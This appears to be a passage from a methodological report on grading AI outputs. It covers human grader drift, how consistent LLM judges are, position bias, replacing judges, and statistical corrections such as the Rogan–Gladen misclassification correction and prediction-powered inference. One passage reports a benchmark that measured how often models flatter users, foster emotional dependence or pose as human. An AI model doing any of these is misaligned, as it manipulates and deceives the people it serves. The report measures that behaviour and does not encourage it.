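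Adjudicators of a disputed rating can first mark the output from the source material alone, then read the arguments and record whether their verdict changes. An evaluator who keeps both decisions can count how often the arguments changed the verdict. The disputed labels should not count toward the final verdict.

### Checking for drift

A grader's standard can shift over weeks of marking, through fatigue or because a run of weak outputs makes a mediocre one look good. Evaluators usually check for this by putting outputs the grader has already marked back into the queue, unannounced, and comparing the two marks. Adding a few outputs with agreed expert marks shows whether the grader has become harsher or more lenient. If the standard has shifted, the evaluator retrains the grader and regrades everything marked since the last check the grader passed.

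There is little evidence on grader drift in AI evaluation. HealthBench provides none because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a pathology study in which doctors re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent when they grade chatbots, some of the disagreement between them comes from individual physicians changing their own judgments. Li and colleagues shuffled the items and randomised the order in which their students used the three scales. This spreads the effect of drift across scales and items but does not prevent it.

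### When both readings are defensible

Graders can also disagree without either of them making an error. Suppose a criterion requires a response to advise seeing a doctor promptly, and the response recommends an appointment within the week. One physician may pass it and another fail it because they read "promptly" differently. To train them to agree, the evaluator would have to choose one reading, and should then write it into the rubric.

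HealthBench partly indicates how much disagreement is unavoidable. Physicians had separately tagged some of its conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those whose only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, but on 28.0% of those that lacked context or were ambiguously phrased. Evaluators can therefore probably reduce disagreement by supplying missing facts, though the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This does not answer the objection about rubrics, because physicians can agree that a response acknowledges medical doubt and can disagree about a vague criterion even where the medicine is settled.

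Where graders still disagree, Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the distribution of verdicts instead of forcing one label. If six of ten physicians accept a response, the evaluator records 60%. This distinguishes a response that four physicians reject from one that all ten reject, a difference a single label could hide. The method needs many more graders than evaluations usually have. Estimating the acceptance rate for one response to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 graders, and most HealthBench cases had two.

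A distribution also doesn't determine whether a model passes. Across all of HealthBench's verdicts, 77% were "met". If a case passes only when every physician accepted it, the pass rate falls to about 66%, and if one acceptance is enough, it rises to about 88%. A buyer who requires 70% would therefore reject the model under the first rule and accept it under the second. The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the results, based on which mistake would be worse. Requiring unanimity makes sense for a safety check, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Publishing separate scores for contested and uncontested cases lets readers see how much of the result depends on the rule.

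## Does a model judge give the same rating twice?

A model judge can pass an answer and then fail the same answer a minute later, even though it doesn't get tired over weeks of marking. Experiments measure this by regrading stored outputs, so variation in the tested model's answers doesn't affect the results. Single verdicts are fairly unstable, especially when the judge compares two answers of similar quality, but averages over thousands of items are much steadier.

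### Why identical requests return different marks

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. If a judge gives "pass" a probability of 60% and "fail" 40%, it will fail the answer in about four of ten repeats at temperature 1. At temperature zero it picks the most likely token, so the answer always passes.

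Having a judge always choose the most likely token makes its verdict repeatable but not more trustworthy. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness" and make the same objection to fixing the random seed, the number that determines which tokens are drawn when the judge samples. The problem is worse when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because choosing the most likely token at each step produces only one of many possible lines of reasoning, and its verdict may differ from the one most of the others would lead to.

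Even at temperature zero, the server's arithmetic can make a judge's output vary. Commercial providers process requests from many customers together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and common software changes that order with the size of the batch. The token probabilities therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is selected, and everything the judge writes afterwards may differ.

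Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether other traffic on a server affects a judge's consistency. The server ran software meant to give the same result for any batch size. A judge with openly available weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) ranked ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests, and they repeated the set five times. With no other traffic, two repeats gave the same full ranking 98.7% of the time, counting only well-formed replies. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%. Load alone can therefore make a judge less consistent, but a test of one model on one server can't show that load explains the inconsistency of commercial services.

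Swapping the order of two answers changes the prompt, which may change the judge's most likely verdict, so the judge can pick a different winner for each order even at temperature zero. Changing the labels can have the same effect. Zhu and Zhang asked a judge whether solutions were correct, with the letter A standing for "correct" in one prompt and B in the other. Exchanging the letters tended to reverse the judge's ranking of the solutions, with a median rank correlation of −0.63.

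Finally, the model behind a name can change. Providers can often redirect an undated model name to a newer version. A dated name usually fixes the weights, but the provider can still change the software around them. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges graded the same 977 Portuguese school essays, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale. Those releases were openly numbered, but an evaluator who did not know about such a switch would probably conclude that the essays had got worse.

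### Repeat tests of older and smaller judges

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same material. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. On SummaC, a yes-or-no test of whether a summary is faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha for each judge's agreement with itself was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, in that order. On the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench pairs.

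They also compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight.

| Judge | One run, sampling on | One run, sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance. Their evidence is weak, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than one standard deviation across ordinary runs. The gain from voting, 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run, is more convincing.

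In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The average flip rate, meaning the share of a judge's verdicts on a question that differed from its most common verdict, was 13.6%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions (28%) but gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight others. Two single runs would disagree more than 13.6% of the time, since either could give the less common verdict, and the average flip rate implies disagreement on between 14% and 24% of questions.

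These figures probably overstate the noise in everyday use, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, and a judge has little basis for picking a winner when two answers are nearly equal. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so the 13.6% flip rate reflects both order and sampling. In the temperature test, each judge repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and one question still reached 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. If the order still varied, position bias is at least as good an explanation, because a judge that always picked the first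 answer would choose each answer about half the time.

Yagubyan also found that GPT-4o-mini favoured "A" on 72% of questions. This is weak evidence of position bias, because "A" refers both to the answer shown first and to the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, so a preference for its own writing could produce the same figure.

Setting the temperature to zero appears to improve some judges' consistency more than others'. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at zero. At temperature zero, the spread in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores nearly vanished, and the spread for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini shrank. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved, and Haiku's completeness scores became slightly less stable.

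Lau suggests that the cause may lie in the models' architecture or in how they choose tokens. Another explanation is that some judges broke the required output format and the software misread their scores, so part of the spread may be parsing errors. In Sunkavalli's essay study, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed 44–61% of the variance between repeats for the mid-priced and premium judges, including Sonnet 4.5. Lau's result for Claude therefore may not apply to other tasks.

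### Newer judges and larger benchmarks

Norman and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which includes more recent judges, repeated the judgments of 16 models three to five times at temperature zero. Average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. Despite this reliability, swapping the order of the two answers changed a median of about 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

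Some judges were less consistent on the harder benchmark, and others were more consistent. GPT-4o-mini reversed 12.7% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench, the harder set. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reversal rates about two fifths lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This is probably because they can often tell which JudgeBench answer is correct, whereas the better chatbot reply on MT-Bench is partly a matter of taste.

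Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so the results may not apply to the way evaluators normally run those judges. None of these experiments tested a judge released after the summer of 2026, and current judges may be more consistent.

A model judge's ratings of individual answers can vary between runs while the average score stays nearly the same. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with list answers, GPT-OSS-120B regraded 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time. No model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were 0.027 and 0.066. Random changes in opposite directions largely cancel over thousands of items.

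Small benchmarks benefit less from this. Yagubyan warns that a 13.6% flip rate on 100 questions could reverse the ranking of two models up to 10 points apart. But if the flips are independent, each model's score has a standard deviation of at most 3.4 points between regrades. A true gap of 10 points would then reverse only about 2% of the time, and a gap of 3 points about a quarter of the time.

### The audit of shared services

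Zhu and Zhang had planned to study whether a judge can tell from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be right. Before running the tests, they preregistered the consistency thresholds their judge had to meet. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus on a commercial service, failed twice, so they turned the study into an audit of the judge. The original tests, excluding follow-ups, involved 52,988 request attempts, but the two main results are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

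In the first test, the judge estimated, at temperature zero, the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The researchers ranked the solutions by these estimates and repeated the procedure in the same session. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90, but the estimates typically moved by only 0.007. On about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so there was almost nothing to rank and tiny changes in the estimates reordered them. The low correlation is therefore mostly a result of the task design, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge.

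The second test is better evidence about the judge. The judge ranked ten solutions in each of 100 requests, and the researchers sent the same requests again a day later. Only 78 rankings were unchanged, short of the required 99. However, the top choice matched in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions stayed in the same order. Exact matches are less common because a ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and one swap is enough to change it. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the data can therefore make the same judge look unreliable or nearly perfect. The measure should match how the rankings will be used. If a benchmark uses only the top choice, evaluators should test whether that choice repeats.

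In a follow-up, rankings matched 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% across days, so waiting a day did not explain the disagreement. The problem also appeared across providers. Same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 85.0% for GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 74.0% for Mistral Small. No service came near the 99% threshold, so it was out of reach from the start, and a small pilot would have revealed this. Cost is no reason to skip such a check, since the 100 repeated requests cost about 0.30 yuan, a few US cents.

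### Swapping the order and taking a vote

To deal with position bias, an evaluator can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie.

The procedure doubles the number of requests and leaves fewer decisive comparisons. At Norman and colleagues' median rates, about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs would become ties. For GPT-4o-mini, the JudgeBench share would be 38%. The evaluator should publish the number of ties, because a high number means that the judge can't separate the models well. Showing the answers in random order takes fewer requests, but it only turns position bias into noise, which has to be averaged out over repeats.

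Repeating the request and taking the majority verdict reduces noise from sampling and from the server. Suppose a judge prefers answer A in 80% of repeats and B in the other 20%. With three independent repeats, B wins the vote if it comes up twice or three times:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Voting has cut the flip rate from 20% to about 10%. The same calculation for other flip rates and numbers of repeats gives:

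| Repeats | Flip rate 13.6% | Flip rate 20% | Flip rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 24.7% |

Voting works well on questions that were already fairly stable and poorly on close calls. An average flip rate doesn't show this difference. Yagubyan's questions had an average flip rate of 13.6%, and voting took 11 repeats to match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time. Three would have been enough if every question had flipped at the average rate, but about half the questions accounted for nearly all the flips. On that half, voting took 15 repeats to reach even 90%.

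The evaluator can therefore save computation by running a few repeats on every item and adding more only where the verdicts split. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance and keep every verdict, since repeating until the preferred answer wins would bias the result. Where the judge gives a full ranking, the evaluator can average each answer's position over several repeats. Zhu and Zhang simulated this for Qwen3.7-Plus, and exact agreement rose from 80% with one ranking to 98% with the average of five.

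Voting cannot remove a bias that every repeat shares. Suppose B is the better answer, but the judge prefers A in 80% of repeats because A sounds more confident. A single verdict is right 20% of the time, while a majority vote over 11 repeats is right 1.2% of the time, so voting makes the judge more consistent but less accurate. Swapping the order of the answers would not help, because A sounds confident in both positions.

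Averaging repeated scores also doesn't remove a consistent error. In Sunkavalli's study, a single reading by Claude Sonnet 4.6 was repeatable enough to meet the usual reliability standard of 0.80, but its marks averaged 189 points below the human ones. Averaging a hundred readings would have made the score very precise but still 189 points too low. Correcting that error requires a separate procedure that compares the model's marks with human ones.

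### Yes-or-no criteria and version records

There is only indirect evidence that narrowing the rubric to yes-or-no criteria, as is commonly advised, makes a judge more repeatable. Lau's judges were least consistent on completeness, which depends on what else an answer could have included, and generally steadier on relevance. This supports using precise criteria. But Llama 3.1's alpha was only 0.33 on a yes-or-no task. Yes-or-no verdicts also magnify small changes near the boundary, just as Zhu and Zhang's rankings magnified changes of less than a hundredth in the judge's estimates.

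It makes sense to narrow the question, for example from "Is the answer complete?" to "Does the answer give the filing deadline?", and then test whether the judge gives the same verdict each time. This takes more work on the rubric and often more requests per answer. If verdicts on borderline cases keep changing, the evaluator can record the share of repeats in which the answer passed, as with split human verdicts.

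Recording the judge's version takes almost no effort. The record should include the dated model name returned with each response, the temperature, the full prompt and the order of the answers. Keeping this record does not guarantee identical results. DeepSeek's service returned the same detailed build identifier throughout Zhu and Zhang's test, yet its rankings matched only 87.9% of the time. OpenAI's service returned 19 different identifiers in a day, and pairs of responses with matching identifiers agreed no more often than pairs with different ones.

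Running downloaded weights on one's own server gives more control, but it requires hardware and rules out most of the strongest judges. An evaluator who relies on a commercial service can instead regrade a fixed set of outputs regularly to detect changes in the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points in 1,000, required about 100 essays. Regrading cannot bring the old judge back, however. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

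### Two repeatable judges and nine human raters

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) compared nine human raters with two small model judges that ran on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The raters and judges used a scale from 0 to 100 to score 300 short responses from GPT-2, a very small and old model, to questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Each judge scored every response three times with the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so on 92.3%.

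The two judges' correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15–0.41 and 0.18–0.49. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlations. That figure is remarkably high for open-ended marking and means that the responses differed in ways the raters could readily see. Both judges also scored responses too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. On mathematics, LLaMA's scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen). LLaMA's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's, but they differed more from the human average, by 27.7 points compared with 18.6 for Qwen.

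## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced, or is biased?

Regrading stored outputs with a different judge can change the scores enough to reorder a ranking. An evaluator can use human marks on a sample of the outputs to measure how far off a judge is and correct the score. The correction is fairly safe for a single model but can mislead when the evaluator reuses it for others.

### Two judges, the same answers

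Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, comes with Omni-Judge, a low-cost open model trained to decide whether a final answer matches the answer key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned the benchmark and had five models answer 4,181 of its problems. They marked every answer once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini. Changing to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 7 to 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but it scored GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking 2 to 4 points higher.

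Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They set aside 14 with a flawed problem or answer key. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

The 96.4% figure covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed, about 8% of GPT-5's total, so Omni-Judge was right far more often than the figure suggests. The audit did not check the answers on which the judges agreed, where both may have made the same mistake, or any answers from the other four models. GPT-5's overall score hardly changed between judges despite the 338 disagreements, so Omni-Judge's wrong passes and wrong fails must have largely cancelled out. They did not cancel out for Claude and DeepSeek, and an evaluator could not have known that from GPT-5's score.

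### A newer judge is not always a more accurate one

Evaluators usually replace a judge because a newer or larger model is available. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether such upgrades bring judges closer to human verdicts. It used four datasets and two series of judges: Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in a series showed an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

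Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree on many answers, so replacing one with the other can change scores even if accuracy stays the same. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar agreement with human votes, with kappas of 0.447 and 0.437. But Pro chose each of the two answer positions almost equally often, while Flash chose one position about 62% of the time. An evaluator who switched from Pro to the cheaper Flash and checked only agreement with human votes would have missed this change.

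A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of this difference is noise, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.376 and 0.511, so tiny differences there shift a judge by several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Anyone choosing a judge for a task with objectively right answers should therefore use a test like JudgeBench, where the differences are large enough to tell judges apart.

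Replacing the judge sometimes barely changes how models rank. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether 26 models encouraged emotional dependence, flattered users or passed themselves off as human. With GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge instead, the models' ranking was almost the same (rank correlation of at least 0.96). Their violation rates ranged from about 14% to more than 60%, and differences that large can preserve a ranking despite considerable judge error. The rank correlation doesn't show whether the rates themselves changed.

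### Validating a judge against people

To validate a judge, an evaluator draws a random sample of the outputs the judge will grade, covering every model and category. At least two people grade the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The evaluator then compares the judge's grades with the people's, and the people's grades with one another, because a judge cannot be expected to agree with human graders much more than they agree among themselves.

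*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified 21,600 responses from 16 models, and three annotators independently classified a stratified sample of 1,000. The judges' kappas against the annotators' consensus were 0.857 and 0.868, compared with 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of annotators.

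The judges therefore look about as good as the people, but the comparison slightly overstates how good they are. A consensus is steadier than any one annotator, so agreement with it tends to be higher than agreement between two individuals. When Meguimtsop and colleagues compared judges with individual annotators, kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.922, and the lowest value was below the kappa for every pair of humans. The two judges agreed with each other at 0.942, more closely than either agreed with the consensus. Shared errors would produce this pattern, although the 0.942 figure comes from a different and larger set of responses and excludes about 5% of them, mostly because Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict.

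Evaluations also need to report agreement by category. Models in *SciIntBench* refused 79% of openly improper requests but only 28% of the most disguised ones, where improper help is probably harder to tell from a legitimate answer. A judge could do well on the first group and badly on the second, and a single kappa for the whole benchmark would not show the difference.

Human agreement varies so much between tasks that no fixed kappa can serve as a pass mark. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best judge on PandaLM reached 0.753 against a human level of 0.920, so it has clear room to improve. On a set of technical-support answers, the best judge reached 0.620 and the humans only 0.562. Human labels that noisy can hardly establish how good any judge is, so the higher score doesn't mean the judge is better than the humans.

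In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. They have not yet made this comparison for their own system, an AI coach for dental hygiene students. A small sample makes almost any two figures statistically indistinguishable, so under this rule an evaluator who collects fewer expert marks is more likely to approve the judge. It would be better to decide in advance how large a shortfall in agreement is tolerable and require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse.

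A judge could also agree closely with people without assessing the content of the answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a predictor given only surface features of two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, and 55–67% of the labels across five public datasets. The remedy is to add edited pairs to the validation sample. The judge's mark should stay the same when an answer is reformatted but change when one crucial fact is reversed.

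A judge that marks against an answer key also needs to be checked for whether it follows the key, because it may rely on what it learned in training instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and had judges mark against those. On science questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B as a judge fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge validated on an old key may therefore fail to apply a corrected one.

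### Correcting a judge with known error rates

A validation sample can do more than approve or reject a judge. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, built a benchmark of questions about Korean fire-safety regulations and had GPT-4o mark its own answers as correct or incorrect against the fire agency's official replies. Two of the researchers marked the answers too, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The results, as percentages of all the answers, were:

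| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers, and the judge accepted only 62.1%. The judge accepted 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85 of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.968 of the incorrect ones (its specificity).

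If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the judge will accept a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts and the second counts incorrect answers that slip through. Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard misclassification correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

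$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.621 + 0.968 - 1}{0.968 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.589}{0.818} = 0.72$$

The formula had to return 72% here because the error rates came from the same answers. The formula is useful when the judge later marks thousands of answers that no human has seen.

The denominator, Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates correct from incorrect answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.818, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.2 points, but the better model still scores higher.

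Whether a judge's errors raise or lower a model's score depends on the model's true accuracy. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 scores models too high if their true accuracy is below 75% and too low if it is above. For the fire-safety judge the turning point is about 18%, so it gives nearly any model worth testing too low a score.

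### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Reusing one model's error rates for another saves human labour, but it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, which may not be true. In the fire-safety study, Chae and colleagues found that the judge wrongly rejected answers mostly when the official reply was short and the model's answer was more detailed. A model that writes tersely would probably have fewer answers wrongly rejected.

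Suppose a terse model B is correct on 68% of questions, four points fewer than the original model A. The judge's specificity is the same, but its sensitivity for B is 0.95, so it accepts 0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.032 = 65.6% of B's answers. Correcting that rate with A's error rates gives an estimated accuracy for B of (0.656 − 0.032) / 0.818 = 76.3%.

| | True score | Judge's score | Score corrected with A's error rates |
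|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72.0% | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Model B | 68.0% | 65.6% | 76.3% |
| B minus A | −4.0 | +3.5 | +4.3 |

The judge's uncorrected scores rank the worse model first, and the correction widens its false lead. Dividing by J enlarges the mismatch between the models along with everything else, so the error grows as the judge gets weaker.

Mismatches of this kind occur in real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. In one of the two subjects, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. In simulations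 with a weak judge and a large mismatch, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing a correction. This check needs human labels for every model, so sharing the correction saves much less labeling. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that J is the same for both models, because a small sample can miss a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison. Separate human samples for each model are safer for close comparisons.

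### Many judge marks and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference also combines a judge with a human-marked sample, but it doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge marks everything, and people mark a random sample of the same kind of output. On that sample, the evaluator calculates how far the judge's average differs from the human average, then subtracts the difference from the judge's overall score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate for $n$ outputs marked by the judge alone and $m$ marked by both:

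$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's score on the $n$ outputs. $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's mark on output $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the fire-safety study, the judge's average was 9.9 points below the humans', so the correction raises a judge score of 62.1% to 72.0%.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the judge-marked outputs and shrinks as the judge marks more of them. The rest comes from the human sample and depends on how much the judge's error varies from one output to the next, so a judge that was always wrong by the same amount, however large, would add nothing to this part.

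A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts the weight given to the judge's marks, with more weight for a better judge. At a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the human marks. The table applies each method to an invented case with the fire-safety judge's error rates. People mark 200 answers, and the judge marks those and another 2,000. The intervals use the usual large-sample approximation.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
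|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks alone | 62.1% | 60.0–64.2% |
| 200 human marks alone | 72.0% | 65.8–78.2% |
| Misclassification correction | 72.0% | 66.0–78.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.0% | 67.0–77.0% |
| PPI++ | 72.0% | 67.7–76.3% |

The interval from the judge's marks alone is the narrowest, but it does not account for the judge's bias and misses the true value by almost 8 points. The misclassification correction removes the bias but is barely more precise than using the 200 human marks alone. With ordinary prediction-powered inference, the 2,000 judge marks add as much precision as about 110 extra human marks, and with PPI++ about 220. The number of human marks therefore still limits precision, even with a judge whose J is above 0.8.

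Both forms of prediction-powered inference need a human sample that resembles the outputs being scored. Suppose the evaluator chose a sample that was half correct and half incorrect, to see more failures. The judge's average error on it would be −5.9 points instead of −9.9, and the ordinary prediction-powered estimate would be 68.0%. The misclassification correction would still give 72.0%, because the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. An evaluator who can draw a random sample for each model should use PPI++, and one who has to use a sample with a different mix of correct and incorrect answers should use the misclassification correction.

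### Changing the judge in practice

To replace a judge cleanly, the evaluator starts while the old judge is still available. The evaluator keeps every output and sets aside an anchor set, a fixed sample of outputs that covers every model, every category and the full range of quality. Both judges score this set. If the budget allows, the new judge also regrades the remaining outputs, so that every score in the comparison comes from one judge. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes how much the scores shifted between judges on the anchor set, and nobody should compare scores from the two judges without accounting for that shift.

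Suppose the anchor set has 200 answers, and the new judge fails 20 that the old one passed and passes 6 that the old one failed. The score falls by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12. Evaluators should publish both counts along with the difference, because 13 changes in each direction would leave the average unchanged but could still reorder the models. Each judge should mark the anchor set twice, because some of the 26 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

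In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher, using 348 research proposals and three upgrades of open-weight judges. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear on code reviews.

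Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could correct for the change. A formula that converted old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of how much the shift varied from proposal to proposal, even for Qwen, where the average shift was easy to correct.

If a pipeline had used each judge to select the best 30% of proposals, upgrading the judge would have replaced 37% to 59% of the selection. Much of that turnover came from variation between runs of the same version. Zhang and Yang ran each version twice and found that upgrading added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, beyond what rerunning the same version produced.

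The researchers propose three checks on the anchor set, in this order. If the new judge gives most outputs the same score or can't separate good ones from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If it changes the ranking of the outputs more than repeated marking does, the evaluator should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, the evaluator can use a conversion formula. The procedure takes about 200 requests, but its thresholds are provisional because the researchers settled them after seeing much of the data.

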